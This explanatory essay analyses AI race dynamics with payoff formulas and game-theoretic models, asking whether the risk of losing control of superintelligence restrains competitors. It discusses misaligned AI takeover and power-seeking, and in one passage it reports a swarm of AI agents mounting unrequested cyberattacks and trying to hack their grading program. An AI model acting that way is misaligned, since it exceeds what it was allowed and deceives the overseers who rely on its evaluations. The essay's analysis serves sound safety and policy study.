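# Does the risk of losing control of AI weaken the incentive to win an AI race?

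## What the winner of an AI race stands to gain and lose

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The furthest goal is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. The contestants expect an enormous prize for building it first. Many of them also warn that the winner may lose control of its own system, in which case winning could bring no benefit or do great harm. If they believe this, their incentive to be first should weaken. Whether it does depends on how large the danger is relative to the prize, what each side expects the other to do, and whether the people in charge let the danger affect their decisions.

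### Who is racing, and for what

The leading American AI developers are companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes an outright race for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic ahead at the time. Ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic cited a total addressable market (all the revenue its products could in principle compete for) of $30 trillion.

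Governments have their own interest in winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended racing to artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. On the Chinese side, opponents of a halt to superintelligence research point to Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wu has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

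It is less clear that the two countries are running the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress because of Beijing's priorities and constraints on their industry. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, question how real the race is. But a government that thinks a rival is close behind has the same reasons to hurry whether or not it is right.

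For a state, the largest gain is military. Katzke and Futerman reconstruct the case for racing as the argument that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower all the others. This would require a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could match a gradual one or attack the project before it succeeded. The system would also have to defeat the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If either condition fails, coming first is worth much less. Even if both hold, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy that its supporters wanted to defend.

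Developers talk more about benefits to everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei also has a defensive reason for building it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says bluntly that authoritarian states must not get there first. Stopping a rival from winning is a different goal from winning, so it belongs in a different part of the payoff calculation.

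### What losing control means

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control goes further, in that people can no longer correct or stop the misaligned system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. But Apollo Research, a safety lab, found existing definitions so diverse that it proposed a scale from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control.

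Losing control of an AI system differs from an ordinary industrial accident because the system may resist the clean-up. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination is hard to contain but is not trying to spread. A capable system with its own goals would have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any goal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes outcomes short of extinction, in which humanity survives but remains marginal indefinitely.

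In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control. Amodei was more alarmed in his September essay, largely because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had mounted cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. The possible harm from losing control therefore varies enormously, and much of the disagreement about racing comes from people picturing different levels of harm.

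### The expected value of going first

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes down the payoff of the side that deploys first. When the winner takes the whole prize, it is:

πV − (1 − π)D − I

Here V is the prize, which is what an actor gains by being first and keeping control of its system. The control probability, π, is the chance that whoever deploys first keeps control, so 1 − π is the chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe cost, D, is the loss each actor suffers if control is lost, whoever caused it. I is the cost of deployment. In Tan's full version, the runner-up also keeps a share of the prize, which makes V smaller for the leader.

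To illustrate how the quantities combine, suppose that V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 500. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured these quantities.

| What the actor assumes | Calculation | Value of going first |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to keep control | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| It has a 20% chance of failure, which only forfeits the prize | 0.8 × 100 − 10 | 70 |
| It has a 20% chance of failure, which costs 500 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 | −30 |

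The chance of losing control lowers the expected value of winning from 90 to −30, and this drop of 120 points is the risk discount. The chance of ending up without the prize accounts for only 20 of those points, and the catastrophe accounts for the other 100. An executive who thinks a failed superintelligence would only waste money will therefore find the race almost as attractive as before, even if they admit that failure is quite likely.

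The value reaches zero when the risk of losing control is (V − I)/(V + D), here 90/600, or 15%. If D were 1,000, the break-even risk would be about 8%. Roussel and colleagues happen to use the same 15% for the risk from racing in their own model, based on surveys of AI researchers. They also assume that the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from winning, reasoning that no strategic gain could offset the collapse of civilisation.

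All of these are the decision-maker's own estimates. A leader confident enough to put π at 0.95 would calculate a value of 60 for the same prize and catastrophe. D counts only the losses the actor cares about. Carlsmith observes that a less than fully altruistic actor can accept quite different risks from those humanity as a whole would accept. He also notes that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, national strength and even scientific discovery, and some may do so again.

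In Tan's model, π rises with τ, the time spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. Raising π from 0.8 to 0.85 takes about 18% more research time and lifts the value in the example from −30 to zero. This makes it attractive to pace development, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, but a rival may use the same time to catch up.

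### Why a bad prize can still be worth racing for

So far the formula has used zero as the payoff of holding back, but a real actor considers what would actually happen if it held back. The first-mover incentive is the expected payoff of going first minus the expected payoff of holding back. People often confuse this incentive with the value of winning.

The value of going first and the first-mover incentive can have opposite signs. Suppose going first is worth −30, as above, but holding back is worth −40 because the rival would probably use the time to dominate. The actor expects to lose by going first but deploys anyway because holding back looks worse, so the first-mover incentive is +10. Now suppose a safe win is worth 90, while a share in a slower joint project is worth 95. Winning is very valuable, but the first-mover incentive is −5.

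Even if the risk of losing control lowers the value of winning enough to make victory unattractive, a side may therefore still race, especially since a rival that deploys anyway would expose it to the same catastrophe. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states also lowers the payoff of holding back, without changing V.

Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is the absence of pressure to strike first or race ahead. It depends on how each side compares acting first with waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by favouring weapons that could survive one. A side whose weapons will survive has less need to strike first. But two governments that regard victory in an AI race as nearly worthless may still race if each thinks that waiting is worse.

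Nuclear deterrence makes the distinction easy to miss. In Tan's version of the standoff, waiting means survival and has a payoff of about zero, so the value of striking first and the incentive to do so are equal. With the figures above, and π now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the prize would have to reach 137.5 for a strike to break even. If war were more destructive, the prize would have to be larger still. Anyone who applies this intuition to AI is assuming that waiting is safe there too.

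### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models of such a rivalry. In the tables below, 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

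If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each. Promises do not help much, because each side would gain by breaking them.

In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races:

| | B restrains | B races |
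|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of each side's best and second-best outcomes has changed. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither side gains by racing alone. A mutual race is also stable, and a side that doubts the other's restraint will race to protect itself.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power make racing alone worse for a state than mutual restraint. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while the other races. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint is generous. If it were 3, the state would need to see a better than even chance that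 its rival will hold back.

Roussel and colleagues respond to critics who see a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States falls behind if it stops while China continues, so each state gains by breaking any agreement. They disagree about whether a state would still want to race if it knew that its rival had stopped. If mutual restraint is worth zero, racing alone in the earlier example is worth 90 when control is certain and −30 when there is a 20% risk of catastrophe. A large enough discount for that risk can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each state prefers to stop if its rival does, but each still has to trust the other to stop.

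### How to tell whether anyone applies the discount

Acknowledging the risk is not enough to stop a race. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept competing. A warning that promises nothing is a weaker commitment than a public promise of restraint, which Katzke and Futerman class as relatively weak because a state that breaks it loses little besides credibility.

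Conduct is a better test. An actor applies a discount when the risk leads it to give up something valuable in the race, such as time, revenue or part of its lead. A company that delays a model because it lacks chips has not applied a discount. Much safety work also earns back its cost, so doing it is not necessarily evidence of a discount. In Carlsmith's example, nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that killed the cat, so a manufacturer has to fix that problem to have a product it can sell.

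The size of the sacrifice matters too. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The company accepts this delay because of the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the delay is very small and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Accepting such a delay is evidence that a company discounts the value of winning because of the risk, though possibly by very little.

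The test is less informative about an actor that gives up nothing. The actor may never have taken the risk seriously, or it may privately value winning at −30 and race anyway because it values holding back at −40. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what the actor would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

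## Models in which the risk of losing control restrains the race

Game theorists can work out what each side in a race would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped, or sure that it had not, which nobody can observe in a real race. In several of their models, a large enough risk of losing control makes restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back, but the same risk has much less effect when the rival races.

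### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The safety level therefore corresponds to the control probability π, except that each team chooses its own.

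A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and with n equal teams it wins 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when:

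s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise precautions shrink as teams multiply, as they hate one another more, and as skill matters less compared with risk-taking (a small μ). With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | What each team knows about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 25% |
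| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 70% |
| 2 | 1 | Its own only | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's | 52% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information about capabilities affects safety. In their model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more safety risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, so a narrow lead is dangerous. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less safe than knowing only one's own, and it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

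A team with an enmity of 1 toward its rival considers losing to that rival as bad as a disaster. It has little reason to be careful, because caution mostly helps the rival. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to the rival's victory.

Low enmity does not require goodwill, though. Bitter rivals can act as if they hardly care who wins if they fear disaster much more than losing. Suppose two hostile states each value winning the prize at 1, going without it at 0, and a disaster at −5. Winning is then 1 better than losing and 6 better than disaster, so e is 1/6 however much the states dislike each other. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose total safety whenever μ is at least 1/3. At e = 1, they would do so only if μ were at least 2.

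### A catastrophe worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues separate the two feelings by giving the harm from catastrophe its own term, C, expressed as a multiple of the prize's value. C corresponds to D/V in the earlier formula and can be greater than 1. They also replace the sliding scale of safety with the choice they think governments face, which is to pause (s = 1) or race (s = 0.85). They chose the 15% risk from racing themselves rather than taking it from a survey. It falls between a median of about 5% for extinction and an older estimate of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes.

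A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, W = 1. The expected payoff of state i against state j is:

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The first bracketed part applies if i's system arrives first, and the second applies if j's does. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of catastrophe, but both sides suffer if one occurs.

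Take two equally capable states and a winner-takes-all prize. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, while a state that races against a pauser has an 80% chance. The payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| **Race** | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Beside a rival that pauses, pausing pays once C exceeds 1.5. Beside a rival that races, it pays only once C exceeds 7.5. The appendix has general formulas for the two thresholds, in which B is the boost in speed from racing and exp is the exponential function:

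- Rival pauses: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P(lose) − 1
- Rival races: C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × P(lose) − 1

Here P(lose) is the chance of losing when both states make the same choice. Win chances of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to exp(B) = 4, for which the formulas also give 1.5 and 7.5.

The thresholds are so far apart because pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe much more when the rival also pauses. If the rival pauses, a state that races raises that risk from zero to 12%. If the rival races, pausing lowers the risk only from 15% to 12%, and the state's own chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%. Few governments would give up most of their chance of winning to reduce the risk by three percentage points, unless they thought the catastrophe would be immensely terrible.

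Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption:** Both states race, and no other outcome is stable. With equal states this happens when C is below 1.5.
- **Trust:** A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. This is the trust dilemma, and it covers the whole range from 1.5 to 7.5.
- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause. Above 7.5, each would do so whatever the other did.
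- **Subversion:** The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the frontrunner would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between 2.4 and 3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50%. A state that is ahead may therefore prefer to pause and still fail to get its rival to do the same.

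The thresholds are sensitive to how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. Racing does less to decide who wins when σ, the measure of technological uncertainty used by Roussel and colleagues, is higher. For equal states and W = 1, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from about 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but this doesn't fit their formulas, in which one side always wins. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds. With σ at 0.1, reducing W to 0.7 gives thresholds of 0.8 and 5.9.

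*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains the model in plain language and concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to lose. But their conduct is weak evidence of how large they think C is, because two states that both put C at 5 would also spend heavily and race if neither trusted the other to stop.

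### When the rival is already racing

The 7.5 threshold depends on the assumption that a state makes the world a little safer by pausing alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that pausing alone brings no such benefit. The report, written for RAND, an American research organisation, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people in most cognitive work.

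Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development. The country that comes first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the resulting dangers, including misaligned AI. This loss is certain, so c is best understood as an expected loss, the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the damage.

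If a country accelerates while its rival stays cautious, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so that the gain is 24. A country's own payoffs are then:

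| | c = 10, rival at baseline | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 30, rival at baseline | c = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| **Accelerate** | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

If the rival is cautious, raising c from 10 to 30 makes caution the better choice. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 points whatever the value of c, because both countries incur c as soon as one accelerates and neither can avoid it by holding back alone. Mutual acceleration therefore stays stable however bad the catastrophe. Tan goes further and finds that a shared catastrophe need not deter at all.

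A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), reaches a similar result with a simpler model. If both sides pause, each gets zero. If one side builds, it either wins a prize of value V or causes a catastrophe with harm D. Racing against a paused rival is worse than pausing once the risk of catastrophe exceeds V/(V + D). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

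The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in that expression, because a paused rival cannot win. Even a strong fear of Chinese or American dominance therefore cannot turn this trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. The fear can still keep the race going, because a side that fears losing must be more confident that the other has paused before it will pause too.

Because real races last for years, Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. When c = 10 in the example, accelerating is still worth 14 more than caution in the final contest. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as it earns at least about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn at least 14 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder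 to sustain as AGI gets closer, when the danger is likely to be greatest.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other. He finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as does the prospect of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible in his series of models once he adds cumulative existential risks, including misalignment.

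### When the prize and the danger grow together

Abraham and colleagues treat the reward for coming first and the cost of catastrophe as independent, which they list as a limitation of their model. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two are closely linked.

Their argument starts from the premise that a decisive military advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because the winner's system would have to defeat every other advanced AI system as well as existing armed forces. Such a jump could happen if AI systems automated AI research and each generation quickly built a better one.

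A sudden jump is also the worst case for control. Methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on a successor that is many times more capable, and researchers would have little time to develop new ones. The race would also draw people and money away from control research. If developers lost control of a system that could overpower every army, they would be as defenseless against it as everyone else.

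In the earlier formula, V, D and 1 − π would all rise. Going first was worth −30 when V = 100, π = 0.8, D = 500 and I = 10. If a faster jump doubled the prize V to 200 but cut the probability of control π to 0.6, going first would be worth −90, even with D unchanged. On this view, an enormous prize, which a politician might cite as a reason to race, is also a reason to think that the winner will lose control of the AI and not keep the prize.

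The argument implies that a fast jump lowers π, but not by how much, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A leader could accept every step and conclude that a fast jump lowers π only from 0.99 to 0.95. With a prize of 200, going first would then still be worth 155. The link between speed and loss of control is also weaker if automated research speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else. But the argument does rule out believing both that superintelligence will arrive fast enough for the leader to defeat everyone else and that it will arrive slowly enough for engineers to fix its faults along the way.

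### Several catastrophes instead of one

Keeping control of the system would not make the winner safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count five routes to a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- A small group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A state goes to war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
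- Repeated disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.
- Competition leads people to hand over power, step by step, to systems that each do as they are told.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to address the others. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. In the running example, another 10% chance of a catastrophe that also causes a loss of 500 would lower the value of going first from −30 to −78.

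It is less clear that these risks weaken the first-mover incentive, because a state that holds back while its rival races remains exposed to most of them. The payoff tables in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. The extra catastrophes lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

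The game changes only when they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it equal to mutual restraint. They justify the reduction by arguing that a decisive advantage may require a lead of many capability levels, and that a rival can steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the lead grows that large. They could justify the same reduction by also counting the catastrophes against a country that races alone, since it too can lose control or provoke a war. That seems a more natural way to include these risks, and it would make their case against racing stronger than it is in their tables.

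Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which starts racing persuades the other side to do the same. They do not say whether a state should race if its rival were certain to. In the terms used here, the rival's deployment probability, r, depends partly on the state's own conduct. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this argument to the United States. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American racing could turn China into the rival that was supposed to justify it.

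### Whose losses count

All of these models treat a state as a single player with one set of payoffs. But a mutual pause may be best for the citizens of both countries, while each country's leaders believe their state would gain most by racing while its rival pauses. The citizens would then be in a trust dilemma and their governments in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how the interests diverge. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival regards those two outcomes as equally bad. It would therefore choose to build, because building carries a 10% chance of ruin and waiting carries a 20% chance.

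Such a state would wait only if it thought the chance of China holding back was above 90%. This is a much stricter test than under the same paper's payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, where a one-in-nine chance that the rival would hold back was enough.

An American might think extinction five times as bad as Chinese dominance, and expect a Chinese project to have the same 10% chance of losing control. Counting only these harms, that person would want the government to wait as long as the chance of China building was below about 36%. If the chance is between 10% and 36%, the government builds even though this citizen wants it to wait.

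Leaders' personal interests can widen the gap. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also competes in domestic politics, where a four-year election cycle rewards short-term decisions. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. In the running example, a leader who counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100 instead of 500 would value going first at 50, while the rest of the country should value it at −30.

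This objection holds even if leaders want to avoid disaster because they would die in it too. A calculation based on the value of humanity's future will still overstate how much the risk restrains them.

### How safe a pause would be

The thresholds of 1.5 and 7.5 also depend on a pause being perfectly safe. Roussel and colleagues set s = 1 for a state that pauses, but one of the two states still wins. Their pause is therefore more like slowly developing a harmless superintelligence than halting development. If a pause meant that nobody built the system and both sides got nothing, the threshold when the rival pauses would rise from 1.5 to about 5.7.

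If the slower path carries some risk of its own, the thresholds change as follows, with the win chances and the 15% risk from racing kept the same:

| Risk if the winner paused | Pausing pays beside a pauser when C exceeds | Pausing pays beside a racer when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 24.5 |

At 15%, pausing would never be worthwhile, because it would slow the state down without making it any safer. The difference between the risk of racing and the risk of pausing restrains a state. Within this model, someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone no matter how carefully people build it has no reason to prefer caution.

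Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the argument that racing makes little difference to safety, because safety researchers may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI would slow their work too. They answer that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have only half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Laws and institutions also take time to adapt, and better models cannot speed this up much. This is a good argument for slower progress but a weaker one for a complete halt, during which researchers would run out of new things to learn from the same systems.

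Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which the risk of disaster can continue during a pause. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, and can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping development does not remove this risk, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. For example, a firm that pauses two units above a threshold rising by half a unit a year stays exposed for four years. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of disaster during those four years would be about 18%.

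Pacing can still be in the firms' interest. Suppose their profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety advances half as fast as AI does when they race. If both keep exactly to the threshold, profits grow by 10% a year without any danger. Both are better off pacing if racing carries a hazard of at least 10% a year. But each firm is tempted to pull ahead alone, since its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium at low hazards, both are at middling hazards, and only pacing is at high hazards. Firms can behave this way even without concern for humanity, because a disaster would end the profits they already earn.

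Information about rivals' progress helps sustain pacing in this model, whereas it increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' older model. If a firm can hide its progress for a while before deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In the older model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take risks. Firms in the newer model can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up.

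In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, two firms that are level with each other pause if they are only moderately above the safety threshold. If they are too far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose years of growth by pausing and still be in danger for most of that time.

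## Models in which a shared catastrophe does not deter

In the models of restraint, if one state holds back, its rival may hold back too. Tan's model (December 2025, revised May 2026) starts later, when both sides are already racing and each expects the other to deploy. Each side can then only come first or second, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect which it prefers.

### Why the catastrophe cancels out

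Two equally matched sides are developing artificial general intelligence, and the game ends as soon as one of them deploys it. The leader pays the cost of deployment, I. If it keeps control it receives the prize, less a share S that goes to the follower:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower pays nothing. It receives its share if the leader keeps control, and otherwise suffers the same catastrophe as the leader:

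F = SπV − (1 − π)D

If the winner takes everything in the running example (V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 500), then S = 0. Leading is still worth −30, but following is worth −100, because the follower faces a 20% chance of losing 500 even though it has built nothing.

An actor choosing between the two roles subtracts one payoff from the other:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In the example, the payoff from leading is 70 higher than the payoff from following. If D doubled to 1,000, the payoffs would fall to −130 for leading and −200 for following, but the difference would still be 70.

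The probability of keeping control, π, does not cancel completely, since a leader that loses control also loses the prize. But this is only a weak deterrent. At π = 0.5, leading is still better by 40, and following becomes the better role only when π is below 0.1. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding for a normal market, but states might if they feared that a rival would build it first.

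### The suicide region

Tan derives two thresholds for the size of the prize. Above the preemption threshold, an actor would rather lead than follow. Setting L equal to F gives:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π) = 10/0.8 = 12.5

Above the survival threshold, leading is worth more than zero. Setting L equal to zero gives:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π) = 110/0.8 = 137.5

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A prize in this range is too small to justify the danger but large enough to make each side want to deploy before the other. The prize of 100 in the running example is in this range.

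The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, or 125. If D doubled, the survival threshold would rise to 262.5 while the preemption threshold stayed at 12.5, so the width would double to 250. In Proposition 3, the paper subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold and reports that the result rises with D, when it falls. The paper is still correct that a worse catastrophe widens the region.

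With equally safe rivals, the advantage of leading stays at 70 whatever D is, so this result does not show that fear speeds up the race. A worse catastrophe only means that more of the deployments that happen anyway have a negative expected value. For example, a prize of 200 is worth the risk when D is 500 but falls inside the suicide region when D is 1,000.

Tan also considers a social planner, who decides for both sides and counts both sides' losses. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, so it would deploy only if the prize reached 262.5. Even an actor with no rival would deploy too early by this standard, because it counts only its own loss.

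The gap is striking when expressed as time. If the prize stays at 100 and π rises with research along Tan's learning curve, the three decision-makers would wait this long:

| Who decides | Control probability at which deployment pays | Research time, with the racer's as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A racer comparing leading with following | 0.10 | 1 |
| An actor with no rival | 0.85 | 18 |
| A planner counting both sides' losses | 0.92 | 24 |

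A planner who also counted the losses of countries outside the race would wait longer still.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

In Tan's nuclear comparison, waiting is worth zero, rather than −100 as in the AI race. The prize that would justify a first strike is 137.5, the same as the survival threshold.

A credible threat of retaliation raises the nuclear threshold much further, because it lowers π, the chance of disarming the enemy. At π = 0.1, the prize would have to reach 4,600. The loser of an AI race has no such threat. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. A country that holds back cannot build its own superintelligence in response after its rival has won.

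This difference is real, but Tan also makes different assumptions about the opponent in the two cases. Waiting is worth zero in the nuclear case only if the enemy does not attack. A government convinced that enemy missiles were about to launch would value waiting far below zero and might strike first. Waiting in the AI race would also be worth zero if the rival did not deploy. The threat of retaliation gives a nuclear opponent a strong reason to wait, but an AI rival might wait even without that threat, particularly if it fears losing control of its own system.

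### When fear of catastrophe adds to the incentive

The cancellation is exact only when both sides are equally likely to keep control. Many actors think they are more careful than their rivals, as Tan notes of several heads of AI companies. With separate control probabilities and a winner that takes everything, the advantage of leading becomes:

L − F = π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the value an actor places on preventing a less careful rival from deploying. If an actor puts its own control probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, the premium is 100, and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. Doubling D raises the advantage to 270, so the actor who fears the catastrophe most has the strongest incentive to go first.

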